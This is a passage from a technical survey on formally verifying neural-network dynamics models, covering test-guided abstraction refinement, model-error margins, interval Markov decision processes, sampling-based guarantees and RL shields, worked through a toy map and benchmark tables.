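The first version of Yogi handled only single procedures with integer variables. *The Yogi Project* (Nori, Rajamani and colleagues, 2009) describes a later version based on the DASH algorithm, which keeps the stored tests, region graph and frontier but also handles pointers and procedure calls. When the frontier falls on a call, DASH first checks whether a rough summary of the procedure rules out the path. If it doesn't, DASH tries to generate a test that passes through the procedure, and analyzes the procedure in detail only if this fails.

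The evaluation of Yogi covered 69 Windows Vista drivers and 85 properties, for a total of 5,865 runs. The drivers had more than 300,000 lines of code in total, and the largest had more than 30,000. Yogi finished 95 percent of the runs. In 129 runs it gave a result where SLAM ran out of time or memory. The full set took Yogi about 32 hours on a four-core machine, compared with more than 69 hours for SLAM.

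They also published results for 16 drivers that they considered representative, with a limit of 30 minutes per property. The following table sorts them by the ratio of SLAM's time to Yogi's:

| Driver | Lines | Properties | SLAM minutes | Yogi minutes | Ratio | SLAM time-outs | Yogi time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fdc_fail | 9,251 | 50 | 117.6 | 8 | 14.7 | 0 | 0 |
| serenum | 6,011 | 38 | 95.6 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 1 | 0 |
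| serial | 31,861 | 21 | 203.9 | 28.1 | 7.3 | 3 | 0 |
| serial1 | 32,385 | 21 | 142.4 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 3 | 0 |
| parport | 34,196 | 19 | 91.2 | 26.1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| incomplete1 | 1,558 | 29 | 16 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| toastmon | 1,505 | 32 | 16.6 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| pscr | 5,680 | 37 | 55 | 26.4 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1394Diag | 2,745 | 23 | 121.4 | 68.8 | 1.8 | 3 | 0 |
| toastmon1 | 1,539 | 32 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
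| kbdclass | 7,132 | 36 | 125.5 | 90.4 | 1.4 | 2 | 0 |
| daytona | 565 | 29 | 106.9 | 77.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1394Vdev | 2,757 | 22 | 90.7 | 72.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 |
| kbdclass1 | 7,426 | 38 | 124.9 | 115 | 1.1 | 2 | 0 |
| modem | 3,467 | 19 | 18 | 22.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| diskperf | 2,351 | 31 | 36.8 | 100 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

On these drivers, Yogi took about 11.5 hours in total and SLAM about 23. Yogi had one time-out and SLAM had 18. Yogi was slower on two drivers, modem and diskperf. The speedup varied a lot and didn't simply follow the size of the driver. Yogi was almost 15 times as fast on fdc_fail, but only 8 percent faster on the slightly smaller kbdclass1.

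The evaluation is good evidence that the combination works on real software, but weaker evidence of how much the tests contribute, because it compares two complete tools that also differ in other ways, and Yogi's developers ran it.

SMASH, the algorithm in the 2010 paper on compositional analysis by Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, stores the may and must facts it finds about a procedure so that later calls can reuse them. A neural dynamics model applies the same function f at every step, so the missing and witnessed arrows of its graph are already facts that later steps can reuse.

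### The loop for an unrolled network

The published evaluations of SYNERGY and DASH cover C programs, but the loop carries over to a network. Unrolling the network over k steps means connecting k copies of it, so that the output of each copy is the input of the next. A round for a path a₀, a₁, …, aₙ with its frontier between aₖ₋₁ and aₖ would look like this:

1. Search for an initial state x₀ in a₀ whose run passes through a₁, …, aₖ₋₁ and lands in aₖ after k steps.
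2. If the search succeeds, run the network from x₀ well beyond step k and store the whole run. Stop if it enters the unsafe set.
3. If the search fails, compute a region that contains every state of aₖ₋₁ that steps into aₖ, and cut aₖ₋₁ along its edge.
4. Enclose the images of the new parts, and check which of the parts each earlier enclosure overlaps.

Running the network and comparing enclosures with cells take little time, and interval arithmetic takes about as much work as two runs. An exhaustive search for x₀ and an exact calculation of the states that step into aₖ require much more computation.

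Each handwriting model of Yang and colleagues has 20 relu neurons, so five connected copies have 100. In the worst case, an exhaustive search must consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Keeping the combination from the first four steps of a stored run, as in directed testing, would shorten the search. The state after four steps is then a linear function of x₀, and only the 20 units of the last copy can still vary, which gives at most about a million combinations. A gradient search through the five copies would need even less time.

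Neither shortcut proves that x₀ doesn't exist, but this can't make the result wrong, because cutting a cell is always valid and only the verifier deletes arrows. At worst, the loop makes an unnecessary cut.

The loop does well on the initial set [1, 1.551], where random tests usually miss the failure. Make this set a cell and let (1.551, 2) be the next one. A first test from 1.2 never leaves the initial cell. The path to the error leads through (1.551, 2), so the search looks for an initial state that steps into that cell, and it returns, say, 1.5505. The run from there is

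1.5505 → 1.552 → 1.558 → 1.582 → 1.678 → 2.062 → 3.35.

The search had to look only one step ahead, and simulating the run found the rest of the failure without a single cut.

If A is the initial set, the same loop never ends. All tests from A settle at 1.2, so the frontier lies at the limit of where B's states can go. Cutting off the states that step into refuted cells gives cuts at 1.9125, 1.6625, 1.640625, 1.578125 and so on, approaching 1.55 without reaching it. There is therefore always an arrow from the lowest part of B to the part above it. To end the loop, the optional generalization step would have to produce a simpler boundary. Halving the cell works here because the cut at 1.5 completes the proof immediately, so a practical version for networks could alternate between exact cuts and halving.

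## Disturbances, control inputs and model error

So far each state x has had exactly one next state, f(x), and every verdict has been about the network itself. Suppose instead that the next state is f(x) + w, where w can be any number from −0.2 to 0.2. The state 0.9, which used to step to 1.05, can now step anywhere from 0.85 to 1.25.

The number w could stand for a gust of wind, a motor command, or the difference between the network and the system it models. The interval of next states is the same in each case, but the meaning of a must transition depends on what determines w.

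### Who chooses w

- If w is a disturbance, any value can occur at any step. The system is safe if no sequence of disturbances leads to D.
- If w is a control input, the designer picks it at every step. The question is then whether the designer can keep the run out of D.
- If w is model error, nobody picks it. The real system is some function g, and w is the difference g(x) − f(x). It has one fixed value at each state, and all we know is that this value lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

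A random w with a known distribution is a further case, which calls for probabilities on the arrows.

The condition for a may transition from a to b is always the same: some x in a and some w give a next state in b. The condition for a forward must transition varies:

| Reading of w | Forward must transition from a to b |
|---|---|
| disturbance | for every x in a, some w puts f(x) + w in b |
| control input, chosen from the exact state | for every x in a, some w puts f(x) + w in b |
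| control input, chosen from the cell alone | some w puts f(x) + w in b for every x in a |
| model error | for every x in a, every w puts f(x) + w in b |

A must transition needs only one suitable w per state when w is a disturbance, because that value can occur, but when w is model error every w has to be suitable, because any of them might be the true one.

The upper half of A, [0.5, 1), has the image [0.85, 1.1). Setting w to 0.2 sends all of this cell into B, and setting w to −0.2 keeps all of it in A. If w is a disturbance or a control input, the cell has forward must transitions to both A and B. If w is model error, the cell has neither, because each state has only one successor in the real system and we don't know which.

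The two control rows differ when a cell's image is wide. Every state in [1.5, 1.6) has some w that keeps it in that cell, but no single w works for the whole cell, because its image is 0.4 wide and the cell is only 0.1 wide. A controller can therefore hold the system there if it measures the exact state, but not if it measures only the cell. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) use controllers that measure only the cell in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*. Their systems also have disturbances, so the chosen input has to work for every state in the cell and every disturbance.

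### The verdict on A

Without w, A is safe. With a disturbance it isn't, because w = 0.2 at each step gives the run

0.9 → 1.25 → 1.425 → 1.5125 → 1.6 → 1.95 → 3.35.

The same steady push also moves every other state of A into D. A run from 0 reaches D in eight steps, and since f never decreases, a run that starts higher stays at or above it.

If w is a control input, A stays safe because the designer can leave w at 0. Control also makes some otherwise unsafe states in B safe. With w = −0.2 at every step, all runs that start below about 1.617 settle at 0.8, whereas without control the threshold is 1.55. No control input makes C safe, because the next state from C is at least 3.15 whatever w the designer chooses.

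If w is model error, the run into D shows only that we haven't established the safety of the real system. The real system would follow exactly this run if g(x) = f(x) + 0.2, but would keep all of A safe if g(x) = f(x). Both versions of g are within 0.2 of the network, so we can't tell which is correct from the network and the bound alone, however fine the cells. We would need a smaller bound or more knowledge of g.

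| Reading of w | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| no w | safe | every run fails |
| disturbance | every state can fail | every run fails |
| control input | the designer can keep it safe | the designer can't save it |
| model error | undecided | every run fails |

In the game framework of de Alfaro and colleagues, the type of transition to check depends on who moves. The player whose goal we are checking needs a must transition into states that meet the goal, while on the opponent's moves all the may transitions have to lead to such states. A disturbance acts as an opponent of safety, so a proof of safety uses may transitions and a refutation uses must transitions, as in ordinary three-valued model checking. A control input is chosen to keep the system safe, so the designer needs must transitions to prove that the system can stay safe, and may transitions are enough to show that it can't.

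A system can have both a control input u and a disturbance w. If both range from −0.2 to 0.2 and the designer must choose u first, the worst disturbance cancels the best control, and the designer can again protect exactly the states up to 1.55. Some tools for designing controllers use abstractions of this kind. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) describes one that sorts abstract states into winning, losing and unknown for the controller, then splits states on the border to enlarge the set that is surely winning. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) extends the idea to several agents, with must transitions as a lower estimate of what they can enforce and may transitions as an upper one.

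### Carrying a transition over to the real system

Most people who verify a neural dynamics model care about the system behind it, so model error usually matters most. Proposition 1 of Yang and colleagues gives a condition under which a transition of the network also holds for the real system. Suppose the network's output is always within ε of the real next state, and a verifier has enclosed the image of cell a in a box inside cell b. If the box still fits inside b after we widen it by ε on every side, every state in a also moves into b in the real system.

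The proof is that the network's prediction lies in the box and the real next state lies within ε of that prediction, so the real next state lies in the widened box. In the terms used here, the proposition turns a forward must transition of the network into a forward must transition of the real system.

It doesn't cover arrows whose enclosure only overlaps the target, and it doesn't add arrows that the network lacks but the real system has. The second gap can invalidate a proof of safety. For example, after the cut at 1.5, the network's only arrow from [1, 1.5) leads back to [1, 1.5), because the image is [1.1, 1.35). If ε is 0.2, the real next state could be as high as 1.55, so a graph without an arrow to [1.5, 2) could miss a real step. Yang and colleagues drew the arrows of their handwriting graphs without widening and reported no value of ε, so their verdicts apply to the networks, not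 to human handwriting.

The general rule has two parts:

1. For may transitions, widen the enclosure of f(a) by ε and draw an arrow to every cell that it meets.
2. For forward must transitions, require the widened enclosure to lie inside the target.

When the searches from the earlier sections use these transitions, their results hold for every real system within ε of the network. This includes results from the refutation rule that uses only may transitions.

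Abate and colleagues prove the corresponding result for continuous time: every trajectory of the real system is also a trajectory of the network with an added disturbance of at most ε. If the real system has its own disturbance of up to δ, they require the network to match the undisturbed equations to within ε − δ. For a proof of safety, the bounds on the two sources of uncertainty therefore add.

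In a refutation, the disturbance helps the system reach D, while the unknown model error might hold it back. A disturbance of 0.2 still drives every state of A into D if the model error is below 0.05, because the remaining push is then above 0.15, the minimum steady push needed to get past 1.5.

### How much error a verdict survives

A transition holds for errors up to the distance from the image to the nearest edge of the target. C maps to 3.35, which is 0.35 above the lower edge of D and 0.65 below the upper edge, so its forward must transition holds for any error up to 0.35. The proof for A requires that no run leaves [0, 1.5). The highest image in that interval is just under 1.35, so the proof holds for errors up to 0.15.

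| Claim | Largest error it survives |
|---|---|
| every state of C steps into D | 0.35 |
| A is safe (with a cut at 1.5) | 0.15 |
| every run from [1.7, 2) reaches D | 0.15 |
| every run from [1.6, 1.7) reaches D | 0.05 |

The last two rows use the refutation rule. The image of [1.6, 1.7) starts at 1.75, so an error above 0.05 could put the real next state below 1.7, back in the cell it came from. Smaller cells would raise this 0.05 limit.

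The position of a cut also affects the margin. If the cut were at 1.4 instead of 1.5, A would still be safe on the network, but the proof would hold only for errors up to 0.1. The best position is 1.5, where x − f(x) is largest.

Ait Si and colleagues define such a margin in general as the largest ε for which the widened image of a cell under a given input stays inside a target set of cells. They prove that margins based on the property being checked are larger than those from an earlier method, which preserves a general relation between the graph and the system. In the toy map, for example, an error above 0.1 adds an arrow from [1, 1.5) to A, so requiring the graph to stay unchanged would limit the error to 0.1. But A is also safe, so the proof of safety still holds for errors up to 0.15.

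The error bound can also vary from cell to cell. The proof allows an error of 0.4 in A but only 0.15 in [1, 1.5), so a network could be fairly inaccurate in A without affecting the verdict. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) introduced margins that depend on the state because a fixed margin has to suit the worst case everywhere. Its margins also cover measurement errors and delays in control signals. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) describes such fixed margins as extra transitions added to the graph.

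Model error limits how much a finer partition can shrink the undecided region. For ε up to 0.15, every real system within the bound is safe from states up to 1.55 − ε/3 and unsafe from states above 1.55 + ε/3. Between these limits, the answer depends on g. With ε = 0.1, the states from about 1.517 to 1.583 stay undecided in any partition. Just above ε = 0.15, the whole safe region disappears because some real system within the bound then drives every state into D.

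Researchers on world models recently arrived at conditions of the same form. In *D-World* (2026), a robot tests a short sequence of actions in a simulated twin before carrying it out. Each task condition has a margin, which is positive when the condition holds. The twin's margin differs from the real one by at most γ, so if the twin's margin exceeds γ, the condition also holds on the robot. *D-World* handles uncertain physical parameters separately, by checking the corners of a box of possible values, and uses γ only for errors that no choice of parameters would remove.

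*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies world models that work on compressed codes of the true states. Its certificate is a barrier function that is positive on safe states, and the control policy keeps this function from falling too fast. If the model's error is at most γ and the function's slope is at most L, the true system can violate the certificate's condition by up to Lγ, so a steeper function needs a more accurate model. Compression adds a problem that γ doesn't measure, because two true states can share a code and the certificate then assigns them the same value even if only one is safe.

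### Witnesses and replays

The network sends the state 1.95 to 3.15. If ε is 0.2, the real next state lies between 2.95 and 3.35, and the lower part of that range is outside D, so 1.95 isn't automatically a witness for the real system.

A witness carries over to the real system if it lands deep enough inside the target. The value 3.15 is 0.15 above the edge of D, so the real system also steps into D if the error is at most 0.15. The solver's witness at 1.9125 lands exactly on the edge, so it has no margin for error. A falsifier for the real system should therefore look for the witness that lands deepest inside the target instead of stopping at the first one it finds.

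Longer runs require a smaller error, because the map can magnify it. In the run 1.6 → 1.75 → 2.35 → 3.35, the state may be off by ε after one step. The second step multiplies this error by the slope of 4 and adds another ε, so the state may then be off by 5ε. It is sure to lie in C only if 5ε is at most 0.35, so the real system is guaranteed to follow this path into D if ε is at most 0.07.

Replaying the run on the real system avoids these calculations. If the real system starts at 1.95 and enters D, then at least one state of B enters D, and no value of ε is needed to show this. If it doesn't, other states of B still might.

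The replay is useful in either case because it measures the error at one state. If the real system went from 1.95 to 2.9, the error there would be 0.25, which would disprove a claimed bound of 0.2. Every verdict that relied on that bound would then need to be rechecked.

Some systems do not allow a replay, either because they cannot be put into the chosen state or because the replay would cause damage, as when the model predicts that a quadrotor will crash. A trusted simulator is the usual substitute, but a replay there yields a witness for the simulator, which has its own model error.

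### Certified bounds when the equations are known

If the real dynamics are available as equations, a verifier can prove that an error bound ε holds throughout a region. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, divide the region into boxes and replace the equations in each box with a linear approximation whose error they can bound. A network verifier then searches each box for a state where the network could be off by more than ε. If it finds one, they evaluate the true equations at that state. They record the violation if it is real, and otherwise split the box and try again.

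They compared this with dReal, a solver that reasons about the nonlinear equations directly and that earlier work had used. The table shows some of the results for networks with three layers of 64 neurons:

| System | Variables | Certified ε | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.165 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
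| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 49 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 s | over 1 hour |

The largest example in this comparison, a spacecraft with five state variables and two control inputs, took 95 seconds. The models are in continuous time, so ε bounds the error in the rate of change, not in the next state. Over a time step of 0.02, an error of 0.06 in the rate shifts the next state by roughly 0.0012.

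An experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues shows that a low average error does not guarantee a small error everywhere. A network predicted the next 50 states of a two-variable system with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. They then tried to certify that no prediction was off by more than 0.1. They succeeded for 99.03 percent of the region and found two starting states that violated the bound. Both states were near a corner, and the researchers note that training data often under-represent such places.

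A partial certificate like this is still useful for a graph. Cells inside the certified part can use ε = 0.1. Any other cell needs a larger bound. If none is available, it needs a may transition to every cell, including the cell that represents everything outside the region.

The method becomes slow for large networks. In another test, a network with about 67,000 parameters approximated a reference network with 4.2 million. Checking a bound of 0.6 on a region 60 units wide in each of three variables took 89 hours.

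### Bounds from measurements

For many real systems, we have measurements but no trustworthy equations. Each measured step gives the model's error at one state. Measurements can therefore refute a bound on the error over all states but can't prove it, just as samples can refute a forward must transition but can't prove it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a strict version of this in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* for a fixed sequence of control inputs, a model, and a finite set of measured steps of the real system. If the planned run passes through a gap in the data, two possible systems can match every measurement and still differ by any amount inside the gap. A method that is correct for all systems that fit the data must then give either no answer or an infinitely wide range of outcomes. A finite range requires an assumption about how the model's error behaves between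 the measurements.

ForeReach assumes a limit on how fast the error changes from one state to another. Suppose we measure an error of 0.02 at the state 1.3 of the toy map, and the error's slope is never more than 0.5. At 1.5, where the proof for A has the smallest margin, the error is then at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is within the permitted 0.15. If the slope could be as high as 1, the bound would be 0.22, and the proof would fail.

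Huang and colleagues compared ForeReach with methods that fit an error bound to the measurements and apply it everywhere. In a test on a simple moving point, one of these methods certified every plan that left the measured area. None of its predicted ranges contained the true trajectory, and half of the certified plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of these plans, but it certified 99.8 percent of the safe plans inside the measured area.

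More data made the fitted bound worse on a six-variable vehicle model. With 25 measurements, its ranges contained 42.2 percent of the true trajectories outside the measured area. With 400 measurements, they contained only 4.5 percent, because the new measurements all came from inside that area, where the error was small, and so tightened the bound everywhere.

ForeReach depends entirely on its assumed slope limit. In one test, Huang and colleagues supplied a limit about 32 times too small. The measurements didn't contradict it, and the method certified a plan that hit an obstacle. When the limit was halved again, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions. The limit therefore has to come from a source other than the measurements, such as equations whose parameters lie in known ranges.

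Another approach is to estimate the error while the system is running. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts a world model's safety filter, which overrides risky actions, according to recent prediction errors. This improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but according to the paper, the method reacts to errors after they occur and gives no formal guarantee. A graph built in advance can't use these estimates as its ε because they don't cover cells the system hasn't visited yet.

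The location of measurements can matter as much as their number. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues used plans from a learned policy and kept the number of measurements at 400. Moving the measurements to the areas that the plans pass through raised the share of safe plans that ForeReach could certify from 69.5 to 97.1 percent. For a graph of cells, this would suggest measuring first in the cells whose verdicts have the smallest margins, such as [1, 1.5) in the toy map.

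## Interval probabilities and sampling guarantees

A disturbance of up to 0.2 can drive every state of A into D, but only if it keeps pushing upward for several steps. If w is random, such a streak is rare, and the useful question is how rare. Probability can also come in when the model itself isn't random, because someone tests it on randomly chosen states. A figure of 99 percent therefore has two possible meanings:

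- With random dynamics, a run from a given state stays safe 99 times out of 100.
- With random samples, 99 percent of the states behave as the graph predicts, and each state behaves the same way every time.

### Two bounds on every arrow

Suppose w is equally likely to take any value from −0.2 to 0.2, independently at each step. The chance of moving from a state x into a cell is then the share of the interval from f(x) − 0.2 to f(x) + 0.2 that lies in that cell. This share varies with x, so each arrow has a lower and an upper bound that hold for every state in the starting cell.

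The image of A runs from 0.6 to 1.1. From 0.6, no push reaches B, so the lower bound for the arrow from A to B is 0. Near 1.1, any push w above −0.1 leads to B, which is three quarters of the possible values, so the upper bound is 0.75. If we split B at 1.5, the image of [1, 1.5) runs from 1.1 to 1.35. From 1.1, no push reaches 1.5, and near 1.35 only pushes above 0.15 do, so the bounds for the arrow from [1, 1.5) to [1.5, 2) are 0 and 0.125.

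| From | To | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.25 | 1 |
| A | [1, 1.5) | 0 | 0.75 |
| [1, 1.5) | A | 0 | 0.25 |
| [1, 1.5) | [1, 1.5) | 0.75 | 1 |
| [1, 1.5) | [1.5, 2) | 0 | 0.125 |
| [1.5, 2) | [1, 1.5) | 0 | 0.875 |
| [1.5, 2) | itself, C or D | 0 | 1 |
| C | D | 1 | 1 |

A positive upper bound corresponds to a may transition, and a positive lower bound corresponds to a forward must transition. For example, the upper half of A has lower bounds of 0.25 to A and 0.125 to B. These are the two forward must transitions it had when w was an adversarial disturbance. Positive lower bounds also chain like forward must transitions. If every state of a has at least a 50 percent chance of entering b, and every state of b has at least a 50 percent chance of entering c, then every state of a has at least a 25 percent chance of being in c two steps later.

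A graph of this kind is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each successor under each action. For each state and action, the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so at least one probability distribution fits between them. The toy map has only one action, doing nothing.

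### Lower and upper safety probabilities

The bounds do not determine which distribution applies, so the analysis lets an imaginary adversary choose one. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) lets the adversary choose again at every visit to a cell. This suits an abstraction because a run can return to the same cell at a different position.

Let pₖ(a) be the lowest probability, over all the adversary's choices, that a run from cell a stays safe for k steps. For unsafe cells it is always 0. For safe cells,

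- p₀(a) = 1
- pₖ₊₁(a) = the minimum of Σ γ(b)·pₖ(b) over all distributions γ that fit the bounds out of a

The upper probability follows the same recursion with a maximum in place of the minimum. If there are actions, the designer picks the action with the largest minimum at each step. To find the minimum, we first give every successor its lower bound, then assign the remaining probability to the successors with the smallest pₖ, up to their upper bounds.

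In the toy map, the adversary sends as much probability as it can from [1, 1.5) to [1.5, 2), and from there straight to D:

| Steps | Lower probability for A | Lower probability for [1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The upper probability is 1 for both cells at every horizon. For C and D it is 0 from the first step on.

To classify the cells using these numbers, we need a required probability, such as 0.95. A cell is satisfying if its lower probability is at least 0.95, violating if its upper probability is below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. Over two steps, A is satisfying, C and D are violating, and both halves of B are undecided. Over ten steps, A is undecided too.

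These lower probabilities are much too pessimistic. No run from [1, 1.5) can reach D within three steps, because even the largest pushes take it only to 1.55, 1.75 and 2.55. The true probability of staying safe for three steps is therefore 1, not 0.766. The false alarm through B had the same cause. Runs from [1, 1.5) enter the next cell at values below 1.55, but the adversary treats them as if they could jump to D, which is possible only from 1.8625 or above.

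Over unlimited time, the coarse graph's upper probability is the misleading one. It is still 1, but the true probability of staying safe forever is 0, because every run eventually has a long enough streak of large pushes. With cells 0.01 wide, the upper probability also falls to 0, because a chain of transitions with positive lower bounds leads from every safe cell to D.

### Bounds for neural dynamics models

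*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) builds such graphs for trained networks with added Gaussian noise. Unlike the handwriting graphs of Yang and colleagues, these graphs have certified lower and upper bounds on the probability of every arrow.

The image of each cell lies between linear functions that bound the network. A change of coordinates makes the noise independent across variables, so the probability of landing in a box is a product of one-variable probabilities. For a box-shaped enclosure, the upper bound on this probability comes from the point in the enclosure nearest the center of the target cell, and the lower bound comes from the point farthest away. For the transition from A to B in the toy map, these points are 1.1 and 0.6. One extra state represents everything outside the region of interest, and runs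 that enter it never return.

Their main theorem is that, for every initial state in a cell, the true probability of satisfying the specification lies between the cell's lower and upper probabilities. They used 0.95 as the required probability in a test with a car that had to pass an obstacle. All the tests ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Variables | Network | Actions | Final number of cells | Time |
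|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 layers of 20 neurons | 4 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 (the car) | 4 layers of 50 neurons | 7 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 layers of 100 neurons | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The times include refinement, which splits cells that have both a wide gap between their two probabilities and loose bounds on the arrows into them. For the car, this left about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution. In the five-variable test, building the graphs took one and a half of the two hours.

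With Gaussian noise, every state has some chance, however small, of reaching any cell. Whether a bound is zero or positive therefore doesn't distinguish transitions, and the analysis depends on how large the bounds are. The noise also eventually drives every run out of any bounded region, so Adams and colleagues use a logic of finite runs.

Memory limits the method before time does. With 15,000 cells and three actions, storing two numbers for each arrow takes 1.35 billion numbers, or about 11 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, store bounds for each variable separately. If each of six variables has ten intervals, a cell needs 60 pairs of bounds per action rather than a million. The bounds on safety also become tighter, because the adversary has to choose a distribution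 for each variable rather than an arbitrary joint distribution. Their benchmarks include neural dynamics models. On systems with six and seven variables, earlier methods gave only trivial bounds, while theirs guaranteed a probability above 0.95.

### When the noise is unknown too

When the noise distribution is unknown, the bounds on transition probabilities have to be estimated from samples. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) considers the set of successors of a whole cell for each sampled noise value. Fixing the noise value makes the model deterministic, so the earlier may and must tests apply. The share of noise values for which the whole set lies inside the target gives a lower bound on the transition probability, and the share for which the set overlaps the target gives an upper bound.

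The paper then uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way of bounding an unknown probability from a count of successes. Suppose that none of 1,000 noise samples takes any state of a cell into the target. With a 0.5% chance of error, the upper bound on the transition probability is about 0.005. The bound stays above 0 for any finite number of samples, so counting alone can never rule out a transition.

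Extra knowledge of the system can rule out intervals that include zero. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for one class of systems, enough samples ensure that every transition probability is either exactly zero or has an interval that excludes zero. Every remaining transition is then a must transition. For nonlinear systems where only a limit on steepness is known, some intervals can still include zero.

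*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, 2026) combines sampling with separate bounds for each variable. The method assumes a known steepness limit and independent noise, and its confidence guarantee covers every state in each cell. On benchmarks with up to four variables, it certified probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than a leading method that stores joint bounds, and it used up to 23 times less memory.

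### Random samples of a deterministic model

Without noise, each state has one successor again, and the only randomness is in the choice of states to test. Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, pick states at random from each cell, run the system for one step, and draw an arrow to every cell that a sample reaches. Every arrow therefore represents an observed transition, but the graph may be missing some real transitions.

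Their guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a standard form in learning theory. With n cells and m inputs, choose an accuracy μ and a confidence parameter δ, and test at least

M = (1/μ)·(n·ln 2 + ln(n·m/δ))

random states for each cell and input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the following holds for all cells and inputs at once: a new state drawn from the same distribution in the cell follows one of the arrows in the graph with probability at least 1 − μ.

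A share μ of each cell can thus take steps that the graph lacks. If the toy map is divided into A, [1, 1.551), [1.551, 2), C and D, with μ = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the formula requires 189 samples per cell. In [1, 1.551), only the states from 1.55025 upward move to the next cell, and they make up 0.14 percent of the cell. The probability that all 189 samples miss them is about 77 percent. The graph would then show [1, 1.551) as safe, although the run from 1.551 and those from states just below it reach D. The PAC guarantee would still be true, because 0.14 percent is far below the permitted 10 percent.

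Devonport and colleagues tested the method on a ship model with three state variables, using 3,375 cells, 64 inputs, and the same μ and δ as above. This required 23,655 samples for each cell and input, or about five billion steps in all. Building the graph took 18 hours.

The guarantee for a run of k steps falls to (1 − μ)ᵏ. The ship had two minutes to reach its target, in steps of five seconds, so a full-length run has 24 steps. With 90 percent accuracy at each step, the formal guarantee for that run is only 0.9²⁴, or about 8 percent.

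Even this figure assumes that each step starts from a fresh random state of the current cell. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, show why real runs don't work that way. One of their example maps on [0, 1] halves every state above a small threshold and sends the rest back to about one half. With a threshold of 0.01, a state drawn uniformly from [0, 1] has only a 1 percent chance of jumping back in one step. Yet every run jumps back by the eighth step, because at most seven halvings bring any state below the threshold.

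### Sampling whole runs

Coppola and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling initial states and following each run for H steps. Every sequence of ℓ consecutive cells that occurs in these runs becomes a state of the graph. One sequence can lead to another if the last ℓ − 1 cells of the first match the first ℓ − 1 cells of the second. For instance, with ℓ = 3, the sequence A, A, B can lead to A, B, B.

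The guarantee is based on N independent runs. With confidence at least 1 − β, a new initial state drawn from the same distribution has probability at least 1 − ε of producing an H-step sequence of cells that the graph contains. The bound ε depends on N, β and the smallest number of sampled runs that together contain all the recorded sequences. For fixed N and β, ε is smaller when fewer runs are needed.

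They applied this to a learned controller that steers an agent around obstacles to a target. From 10,000 runs of 40 steps, they recorded 27 different sequences of length 27, and three of the runs together contained them all. With β = 10⁻¹², ε was 0.00406. Every path in the graph reached the target without hitting an obstacle. The agent therefore succeeds within 40 steps from at least 99.59 percent of the initial states, weighted by the sampling distribution.

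This leaves several things uncovered:

- Up to 0.41 percent of the initial states may fail, and they could all lie together in one corner.
- If a user or another program chooses the initial states differently, the percentage no longer applies.
- The guarantee ends after 40 steps.
- Random sampling almost never finds a behavior that only isolated states have, such as the toy run that stays at 1.55.

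Removing the time limit requires an upper bound on how long a new behavior can take to appear. Coppola and colleagues used such a bound for the halving map to derive a guarantee for unlimited time from nine-step runs, with ε = 0.0035. They also derive such bounds for stable linear systems from a known contraction rate. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists later work by the same group that extends the approach to general unknown deterministic systems and to uses beyond verification.

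### Shields built from sampled transitions

A shield restricts a learning agent to actions that keep it safe. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, build shields from sampled transitions. They divide the state space into a grid and simulate one period from evenly spaced points in each cell, using worst-case noise values where these are known. They treat an action as safe in a cell if every sampled successor lies in a cell from which the agent can stay safe.

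Their main test is a ball that the agent must keep bouncing by deciding every tenth of a second whether to hit it. To challenge each shield, they let an agent act at random under it for a million runs. They also built shields with JuliaReach, a verifier that encloses all successors:

| Cell width | Method | Time to build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 sample points per variable | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
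| 0.02 | 4 sample points per variable | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 sample points per variable | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 sample points per variable | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | initial state rejected |
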